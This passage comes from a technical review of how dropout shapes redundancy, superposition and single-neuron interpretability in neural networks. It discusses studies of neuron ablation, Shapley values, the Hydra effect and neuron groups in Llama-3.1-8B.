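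Duplicate neurons don't increase F. If two neurons both activate only for dogs, the SAE can represent them with one item along the diagonal between their axes. It would need two items if one neuron activated for dogs and the other for cars.

Dropout steadily reduced F, by up to half. The researchers note that one might have expected an increase, because Marshall and Kirchner had linked dropout to polysemantic neurons. They think F fell because copies of features use up capacity. If each feature occupies several neurons, the layer has room for fewer features and drops the less essential ones. In support, they point out that dropout reduced F more sharply in narrow networks than in wide ones, which have more room for copies.

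That interpretation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. Accuracy fell along with F, so some networks may have had fewer features because they hadn't learned the task. F can also fall without any feature disappearing if a few items become more dominant.

Parity is an especially hard task for a network with dropout. If s is the number of ones among four bits, a simple solution uses four ReLU neurons:

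parity = ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2) − 2 ReLU(s − 3)

When all four bits are ones, the contributions are 4, −6, 4 and −2, which add up to 0, the correct answer. But at a dropout rate of 0.5, the penalty is 16 + 36 + 16 + 4 = 72. The noise in the output is then typically about 8.5, even though the answer can only be 0 or 1. Ten copies of each neuron would reduce the noise to about 2.7. This solution needs 12 neurons for three groups of bits, so a layer of 16 has almost no room for copies, while a layer of 128 has room for ten copies of each neuron. The networks may have found other solutions, but this one shows why dropout could be so damaging in narrow layers. Most concepts people care about probably don't depend on such precise cancellation.

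*Superposition and Dropout*, a LessWrong post, adds dropout to the hidden layer of Elhage and colleagues' toy model of superposition. With two neurons and five rare concepts, the model without dropout stored all five as directions arranged in a pentagon. With dropout, it stored at most four, in two pairs of opposite directions, with each pair aligned to one neuron.

Performance suffered here too, and more training didn't fix it. At a dropout rate of 0.15, both performance and superposition fell between their levels at the higher rate and without dropout. A model trained without dropout only until it performed as badly as the dropout model still had much more superposition, so poor performance can't explain the whole difference.

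A rough calculation shows how dropout reduces the pentagon's advantage over two opposite pairs. Suppose only one concept is present at a time, always with a strength of 1, and add up the expected errors for all five concepts. Without dropout, the pentagon has no error, while the pairs have an error of 1 because they leave out the fifth concept. At a dropout rate of 0.5, the totals are about 2.8 for the pentagon and 3.0 for the pairs. Storing the fifth concept now lowers the total error by only about 0.2, and interference between concepts that occur together could easily cancel that reduction.

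Without dropout, the pentagon could have any orientation, but dropout gives the layer a privileged basis, which aligns the pentagon with the neurons. Another LessWrong post, *dropout can create a privileged basis in the relu output*, examines the same effect in the same kind of model. In this respect, dropout made single neurons better carriers of concepts, although a neuron with a concept at each end still represents two.

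Dropout didn't always reduce superposition. When concepts were common and differed in importance, the model with dropout stored the less important ones weakly, in overlapping directions, while the model without dropout left them out. The author suggests that dropout weakens even the most important concepts, which reduces their interference with others and leaves some room for less important ones. The effect didn't appear when all concepts were equally important.

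### More consistent relations between classes

*Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* tested whether one can work out which digit an output neuron stands for without seeing any pictures. It did not measure whether neurons have a single meaning, although its title might suggest that it did. Its author, Lässig, trained MNIST classifiers with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, either without dropout or with a dropout rate of 0.2.

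Each of the ten output neurons has 50 incoming weights. Lässig measured how closely the weights of every pair of output neurons pointed in the same direction, and averaged these similarities over five networks to get a reference. He then shuffled the output neurons of a new network and tried all 3,628,800 orders to find the one that best matched the reference. This identified each neuron's digit correctly 100% of the time in networks trained with dropout and 38% of the time in those trained without it, compared with 10% for guessing. A neural network trained to do the same job scored about 75% and 25% respectively. The networks trained with and without dropout recognised digits about equally well.

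The method can work only if some digits are more alike than others in the last hidden layer. If each digit used separate hidden neurons, the weights of all pairs would be equally dissimilar, and the method could not tell the digits apart. The perfect score therefore implies that digits overlap in much the same way in each dropout network. For example, 4 and 9 might both rely on neurons that detect a vertical stroke on the right.

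The similarities contain no information about single hidden neurons, because rotating the hidden layer would leave every similarity unchanged. We therefore can't tell from them whether those neurons are polysemantic or respond to a single concept. The output neurons couldn't have been ambiguous in the usual sense, because the training labels assign a digit to each one.

The result also reversed at the input end of the network. Lässig used each input pixel's outgoing weights to predict its distance from the centre of the picture. The predictions explained 84% of the variance without dropout and 70% with it. The reason is unclear, but dropout evidently doesn't make every part of a network easier to decode.

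### What "distributed" means in these studies

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the word "distributed". The table shows how three ways of representing "dog" in a layer with two on-off neurons would score on the measures above. Half the pictures show dogs. Redundant and joint information mean information about dogs, and the scores for effective features hold if the SAE finds the obvious items. When a dog is represented by exactly one neuron being on, all four on-off patterns are equally common. In the last row, cars also appear in half the pictures, independently of dogs.

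| Code | Redundant information | Joint information | Total correlation | Group size | Effective features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both neurons are on for dogs | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | 1 | 1 |
| Exactly one neuron is on for dogs | 0 | 1 bit | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| One is on for dogs, the other for cars | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

If a network switched from the joint code to copies, redundancy and total correlation would rise, groups would shrink, and the number of effective features would fall. Researchers observed all of these changes with dropout, so their results don't really conflict. Reing and colleagues call a representation distributed if it depends on the joint state of several neurons. Copying makes a representation less distributed by this definition, but more distributed in the looser, popular sense.

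If dropout only changed a network from using one neuron per concept to using several copies of that neuron, the results would look almost the same, except that group size would stay at one instead of falling. The fall in group size is therefore the main evidence that dropout reduces codes that depend on joint patterns, and it comes from a single study of MNIST networks.

No one applied all the measures to the same networks, so combining these studies also assumes that dropout had the same effect in all of them. The networks with higher total correlation may have had mixed neurons, while those with smaller groups may have had copies.

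### How far small networks can be a guide

Proca and colleagues' networks had 20 hidden neurons and the toy model had between two and five, while large language models have hundreds of thousands. Proca and colleagues say future work should check whether their results hold in larger networks, and *Superposition as Lossy Compression* calls its findings preliminary and exploratory.

Whether a layer has room for copies depends more on how many concepts it must represent than on how many neurons it has. An MNIST network has only ten digits to tell apart, so a layer with hundreds of neurons has plenty to spare for copies. A language model has to represent a vast number of concepts, most of them rare, so neurons are scarce and every copy displaces something else. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* estimated thousands of effective features in a single layer of Pythia-70M, one of the smallest language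 models that researchers commonly study.

Dropout rates are also much lower in language models. Most of these experiments used rates of up to 0.5 or more, but BERT, GPT-2 and T5 used 0.1, and no dropout was reported for the first Llama models. As the earlier calculation showed, a network that is short of neurons gains little from making copies when dropout is this mild. Dropout also can't explain why concepts are spread over many neurons in a model trained without it.

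A large network could also hold copies in different layers, which these experiments couldn't detect. The toy model has only one hidden layer, and the other studies measured redundancy within each layer. A commenter on *Superposition and Dropout* expected dropout in a language model to produce such backups, so that a later layer could repeat a computation that failed earlier.

None of these studies tested how well a single-neuron probe detects a named concept as the dropout rate rises. Gurnee and colleagues' method could test this on language models that differ only in dropout. If dropout produces copies, the best single neuron should do about as well at every rate, and many other neurons should do nearly as well. If it produces mixtures, single neurons should get worse as the rate rises, while probes that use many neurons should stay about as accurate.

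| Study | Network and task | Dropout rates | Measure | Result with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Autoencoder with 256 hidden neurons, MNIST | 0 and 0.5 | Pictures of weights, average activation | Clearer strokes and edges, fewer active neurons |
| Network Dissection | AlexNet, recognising places | Usual dropout or none | Matches with labelled concepts | More object neurons, fewer texture neurons |
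| Proca and colleagues | Two layers of 10 neurons, copying and exclusive-or | 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 | Shares of redundant, unique and synergistic information | Larger redundant share |
| Kerby and colleagues | Two or three hidden layers, MNIST | 0 and 0.5 | Total correlation | About double in later layers, slightly lower in the first |
| Zhang and Xu | Networks with 1,000 hidden neurons, small tasks | Several | Directions of incoming weights | Neurons gather into a few directions |
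| Reing and colleagues | Classifier with three layers, MNIST | From none to relatively high | Size of groups with a joint effect | Smaller groups, more redundant neurons |
| *Superposition as Lossy Compression* | One layer of 16 to 128 neurons, parity | 0 to 0.9 | Effective features, F = eᴴ | Up to half as many features, lower accuracy |
| *Superposition and Dropout* | Toy model with 2 or 5 neurons, reconstruction | 0, 0.15 and a higher rate | Overlap between concept directions | Usually less superposition, concepts aligned with neurons |
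| *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* | Two layers of 50 neurons, MNIST | 0 and 0.2 | Identifying digits from output weights | 100% correct, compared with 38% without dropout |

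## What removing a neuron shows, with and without dropout

If dropout makes a network keep spare copies of its neurons, removing one neuron after training should do less damage than in a network trained without dropout. Researchers have removed neurons from many trained networks, and overall performance often barely drops. Similar results occur in networks trained without dropout, so the small drop is not clear evidence for the dropout argument.

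### Overall accuracy and single classes

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether the neurons that look most meaningful are also the ones a network needs most. They scored how selective each neuron is for one class of images:

selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

Here μ₁ is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ₂ is its average for all other classes. A neuron that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 0.5, and a neuron that is active only for dogs scores 1.

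Morcos and colleagues then removed neurons one at a time and measured how much worse the network did on test images. In a small MNIST network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, it was −0.428, so removing a selective neuron tended to do less damage than removing an unselective one. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. They warned that studying highly selective neurons may be a misleading way to understand a network.

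Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that removing one neuron can greatly reduce accuracy on particular classes even when overall accuracy barely changes. They used a version of AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing a neuron that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a neuron that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. Every class had the same number of test images, so overall accuracy is the average across the 365 classes, and a 23-point loss in one class lowers it by only 0.06 points.

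For more than half of the neurons in the fifth convolutional layer, removing that neuron alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Chance could inflate that figure, because there were only 200 test images per class and the researchers picked the largest of 365 drops. They also rotated the layer randomly and removed one rotated axis at a time. Chance should inflate the largest drop in the same way for these random directions, but their largest drops were smaller than those for neurons.

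Selectivity predicted the damage to the worst-affected class well, but predicted the damage to overall accuracy poorly. The two studies are therefore compatible, because a selective neuron can matter a lot to a few classes and still have very little effect on overall accuracy.

Even so, the network rarely depended on a single neuron to recognize a class. Removing the five most important neurons for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) similarly found that some neurons in another network mattered for most classes, some for particular classes and some for none.

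### Needed after training, or needed to learn

When a neuron is removed from a trained network, the other neurons keep the weights they learned while it was there. Leavitt and Morcos argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) that removal therefore can't show whether the network needed such a neuron in the first place. If later layers rely on a neuron that responds to beds, removing it will make the network worse at recognising bedrooms, but the network might have learned to recognise them just as well without such a neuron.

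*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) tested whether networks need class-selective neurons by training them with a penalty on class selectivity. It reports that the networks could largely do without such neurons, and that reducing selectivity sometimes improved performance.

This answers a different question from the one Zhou and colleagues asked, because a network that can learn without selective neurons can still depend on the ones it has. Also, the penalty applied to selectivity for classes, the labels the network has to output, whereas a neuron for beds or stripes may serve several classes at once. Morcos and colleagues had already cautioned that their results might not extend to such features.

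A neuron can carry information about a concept even if removing it does little damage. Radford and colleagues found a sentiment neuron that could, on its own, be used to classify film reviews almost as well as the whole layer. Leavitt and Morcos cite an experiment in which Donnelly and Roegiest removed this neuron, and the network's ability to detect sentiment hardly changed. Some of the other neurons presumably carried the same information. This may be the clearest example of a neuron from which an observer can read a concept although the network doesn't need it.

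### Giving credit to neurons that back each other up

If two identical neurons both detect dogs, removing either one changes nothing, so a test that removes one neuron at a time gives both a score of zero. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) avoids this by using a measure from game theory. If neurons are added back to an empty network one at a time, a neuron's Shapley value is how much performance improves when it is added, averaged over all possible orders. Whichever dog neuron is added first produces the whole improvement from detecting dogs, and each is first in half of the orders, so each scores half of that improvement.

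The exact calculation is impossible for a large network, so the values were estimated by sampling. In Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 neurons before its output layer, removing the 10 neurons with the highest values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%. Removing the top 20 cut it to 8%, while removing 20 neurons at random made no difference.

So a very small group of neurons can be indispensable even in a network that tolerates the loss of most others. The most important neurons tended to be in early layers, where they responded to simple properties such as light against dark or vertical stripes, rather than to things like dogs or beds. Almost every later computation probably depends on these simple properties, so a neuron can be important without carrying any of the concepts that people hope to find.

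### What dropout protects against

Morcos and colleagues expected dropout to give only limited protection against the removal of neurons, because nothing in training pushes a network to make more copies of its neurons than the dropout rate requires. They tested this by training networks on MNIST with dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. They trained some on correct labels and others on random labels, which a network can fit only by memorising the images.

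All the networks lost very little training accuracy as long as the share of removed neurons stayed below the dropout rate they had trained with. Above that rate, the networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy much faster than those trained on correct labels, which were about equally robust at all three dropout rates. Robustness above the training rate therefore seems to have depended more on what the networks had learned than on how much dropout they had trained with.

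Ghorbani and Zou trained two versions of SqueezeNet, a smaller image classifier with 2,976 neurons, to classify faces as male or female. The version trained with a dropout rate of 0.5 reached 95.0% accuracy, and the version trained without dropout reached 98.0%. With dropout, the neurons' Shapley values were more concentrated around zero, and performance fell less when the most important neurons were removed. But removing the top 30 neurons, about 1% of the total, still destroyed the dropout version's performance.

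The network was vulnerable to this removal even though it had been trained with about half its neurons missing at every step. Dropout chooses neurons at random, whereas the researchers chose the ones that mattered most. At a rate of 0.5, the chance that dropout silences a given set of 30 neurons on the same step is 0.5³⁰, or about one in a billion. Training would almost never have exposed the network to the loss of all 30 at once, so the network had not learned to compensate for it.

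Zhou and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet in which dropout also silenced half the neurons in the fifth convolutional layer. Its overall accuracy was 2% lower than the usual version's. Removing any one neuron from that layer did much less damage to the worst-affected class than it did in the usual version, as the dropout argument predicts. But the damage from removing a neuron increased in the fourth layer, which had no dropout. The network seems to have shifted some of its dependence on single neurons to that layer.

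The same experiment also suggests that dropout does more than make the network copy neurons. Network Dissection, which matches neurons with labelled concepts, found far fewer interpretable neurons in the layer with dropout. If dropout had only led the network to copy its bed neuron, the copies would have matched "bed" as well as the original did. Zhou and colleagues describe the information about each class as scattered across all the neurons, which seems closer to mixing than to copying.

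That is the opposite of what Bau and colleagues found earlier, when the AlexNet with dropout had more neurons for objects. In that comparison, though, dropout never switched off the neurons they examined. Dropout may make a layer's neurons less interpretable when it acts on them directly, although the early autoencoder results suggested the opposite. The layer may also have been too small. With 256 neurons, half of them switched off at any time, and 365 kinds of place to tell apart, it had much less room for copies than a network that recognises ten digits. Each of these results comes from comparing very few networks, so differences between training runs could also have contributed.

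### Language models mostly stopped using dropout

Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) write in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* that dropout rates in language models have fallen steadily, and that large models no longer use dropout in pretraining, the main stage of training on huge amounts of text.

This is because dropout is a remedy for overfitting, which is mainly a danger when a network sees the same examples many times. *No Train No Gain* (2023) notes that so much text is available that even the largest models typically run out of computing budget before they have been through all of it once, but that dropout does help when the text repeats.

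Meta therefore probably trained Llama-3.1-8B without dropout. The report on the first Llama models doesn't mention dropout, but Meta may have used it without reporting it, and may have trained the later models differently. This matters because much of the recent evidence about single neurons comes from Llama-3.1-8B.

Liu and colleagues also trained BERT and two sizes of Pythia (160 million and 1.4 billion parameters) at different dropout rates, with a single pass through the text. The models without dropout predicted text better and scored higher on tests of grammar and question answering. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training also made the models worse than using none.

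They then compared how easily they could change facts stored in the BERT models. They took facts of the same kind and shuffled the answers, so the capital of France might become Rome. An edit had to work when the question was reworded and leave unrelated facts unchanged.

They reasoned that if dropout leads a model to store several copies of a fact, changing one copy will leave the others in place. They tried two editing methods. MEND adjusts the model's weights using the gradient, which indicates how each weight affects the model's error on the new fact. It was slightly but significantly more successful on models trained without dropout. ReFT changes the model's activations along a few directions, and the dropout rate made no significant difference to its success.

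This is the closest thing to a test of the copying idea in matched language models, but it is indirect. Liu and colleagues present the copies only as a hypothesis and didn't look for them. The models without dropout were also better in general, and that alone could have made them easier to edit. And if a fact had several independent copies, it isn't obvious why ReFT could change it equally well. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reason is how ReFT chooses its directions, but they didn't test that. They have released the models, so other researchers could look for duplicate neurons directly.

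### Compensation without dropout

A model can also tolerate damage because its other parts start to behave differently. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports this in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind language model trained without dropout or related methods that skip whole layers at random.

The researchers gave the model prompts that require a fact, such as which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner played. They then disabled one attention layer at a time. Attention layers move information between the words of a text, and they alternate with the MLP blocks. To disable a layer, they replaced its output with its output from a different prompt, and repeated this with 15 prompts.

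They measured each layer's importance by how much its output directly adds to the score of the model's preferred answer, and also by how far that score falls when the layer is disabled. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution. One would expect it to be at least as large, because disabling a layer removes its direct contribution and may also disrupt the layers after it.

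This happened because later layers changed what they did. In McGrath and colleagues' examples, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer after an earlier one was disabled, and several MLP blocks that normally lower the answer's score lowered it less. Suppose the disabled layer had been adding 2 to the score. If the later attention layer now adds 0.8 more and the MLP blocks subtract 0.7 less, the score falls by only 0.5.

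Here a component contributes more only when another is missing, whereas two copies of a neuron would both be active all the time. Training with dropout would favor such backups, but this model developed them without it. Part of the effect may not come from backups. If an MLP block lowers very high answer scores, it will automatically lower them less when they are already lower.

The compensation was only partial, and we can learn little about single neurons from the experiment because it disabled whole attention layers. But it does show that a small drop in performance after ablation is weak evidence that the removed part was unimportant.

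### Six neurons for the word after "an"

The most detailed evidence about single neurons in a large language model comes from the study of Llama-3.1-8B by Shilov and colleagues at Goodfire. They searched for groups of neurons without deciding in advance what the groups should do, whereas Arora and colleagues had started from sentence patterns they chose themselves.

For each of 10 million prompts, the researchers estimated how much each neuron influenced the model's top prediction for the next word:

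influence = |h × ∂ log p / ∂h|

Here h is the neuron's activation and p is the probability of the predicted word. The derivative measures how quickly log p changes as h changes. They kept the five most influential neurons in each layer, linked neurons that appeared together more often than expected by chance, and used an algorithm to divide the resulting network into groups.

They then tested each group on new prompts. Removing the group should change the model's prediction, and keeping the group while removing the other neurons in the same layers should preserve it. (They always kept a few neurons that were influential on more than a fifth of all prompts.) To measure how far a prediction changed, they used the KL divergence between the original probabilities p and the new probabilities q:

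D = Σ p ln(p/q)

If the model was originally certain of the next word, D is −ln of the word's probability afterwards. A fall from 100% to 50% gives a D of 0.69, and a fall to 82% gives 0.2. The researchers counted a D of 0.7 or more as a large change, and a D of 0.2 or less as small enough to say that the prediction had survived.

One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 randomly chosen prompts that ended in "an", removing the six gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping these six plus four of the constantly influential neurons, and removing the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, gave a median of 0.053. For some prompts, removing all six hardly changed the output. After "to give you an", for example, the model could still produce "example", presumably because it had learned the whole phrase.

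The researchers then took 100 prompts on which the group had passed both tests and tried all 64 combinations of the six neurons, with the other neurons in those layers still removed. The last column of the table shows what each divergence would mean for a word the model was originally certain of.

| Neurons kept from the group | Average divergence | Probability left |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 | 94% |
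| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 | 93 to 94% |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 | 52% |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 | 11% |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 | 93% |
| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 | 82% |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 | 51% |
| None | 4.56 | 1% |

The neurons in this group together decide the outcome, but no single one is indispensable, so a researcher who removed them one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. The most striking case is the neuron in layer 14, which produces most of the group's effect when it is the only one left, yet makes almost no difference when it is removed from the full group.

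The other neurons in those six layers were already missing, so they can't have compensated. Shilov and colleagues describe the pattern as redundant voting, in which the neurons make unequal contributions that can partly replace each other.

Such a pattern doesn't require copies or a special backup mechanism. Suppose that without the group, the score for words starting with a consonant is 4 higher than the score for words starting with a vowel, and that each of the six neurons shifts the balance by 2 towards vowels. With n neurons, the probability of a vowel is

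P = 1 / (1 + e^(4 − 2n))

The probability is 99.97% with all six neurons, 99.8% with five, 88% with three and 2% with none. Removing the first neuron barely changes the probability because it was already close to its maximum, even though every neuron contributes the same amount. The real neurons don't contribute equally, but part of their apparent redundancy could come from the probability levelling off in this way.

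### A group that depends on one neuron

Another group, of seven neurons across four layers, helps the model copy a name from earlier in the text. If a passage mentions malware disguised as a file called Delta.exe, and a later instruction to check something stops at "the", the model predicts "Delta" as the next word. Without the seven neurons, it predicts "location".

When Shilov and colleagues removed one layer 23 neuron from this group, the average divergence rose from 0.05 to 7.37. For a word the model had been certain of, that would mean its probability falling from 95% to less than 0.1%. At least some neurons are therefore critical to what their group does, so redundancy in language models is not universal.

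This result needs more caution than the one for "an", because all the other neurons in those four layers were missing except the constantly influential ones. The test shows that the other six members of the group can't replace the lost neuron, but some of the missing neurons might have done so in the intact model.

The same group copies different names in different texts, so being critical doesn't make this neuron a carrier of "Delta" or any other name. It may act more like a switch that makes copying possible, in which case something else would have to specify which name to copy. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the group may work with attention heads known to copy text, but they haven't tested this.

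Small groups like these account for only part of what the model does. With at most 128 neurons per group, the researchers could explain the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts. When they randomly shuffled neurons between groups, keeping each group's size and layers the same, they still got about 3%, so roughly 7 percentage points are above chance. For 3.3% of prompts, a single group explained the contributions of at least twelve layers. Common phrases made up 42% of the groups they classified, while retrieval and computation made up less than 4%.

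The remaining prompts may depend on larger groups, or on small ones that the search missed. For example, the search covered only the last word of each prompt, and at each setting it assigned every neuron to only one group. The true share could therefore be higher than 10.3%. The results also can't show how redundant a typical neuron is, because the method was designed to find compact groups.

### Redundancy has other causes

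If a language model can do without a neuron, that is poor evidence that dropout spread the neuron's concept over other neurons, though people commonly argue this way. McGrath and colleagues' model had no dropout and still compensated for missing parts, and the "an" neurons can replace each other in a model that probably had no dropout either.

In both image experiments that compared networks with and without dropout in the relevant layers, the network with dropout depended less on its most important neurons. So dropout can increase redundancy, although a network can also become redundant without it.

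One reason may be that ordinary training often does not favour concentrating a concept in a single neuron. Without dropout, only the neurons' total contribution matters, as the earlier penalty calculation showed, but training still has to divide that total among them. Suppose ten neurons are equally active for dogs and should contribute 1 in total. Their outgoing weights start at zero, and only those weights can change. The error depends on the sum of the weights, so each step of ordinary gradient descent changes all ten by the same amount, and they stop at 0.1 each, the same split that dropout would have favoured.

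Real networks also adjust their incoming weights, so the share of a neuron that starts out slightly more useful can grow faster than the rest. The shares will usually be unequal, as they are among the six neurons for "an". Dropout would push such a group towards more equal shares, but the group can form without it.
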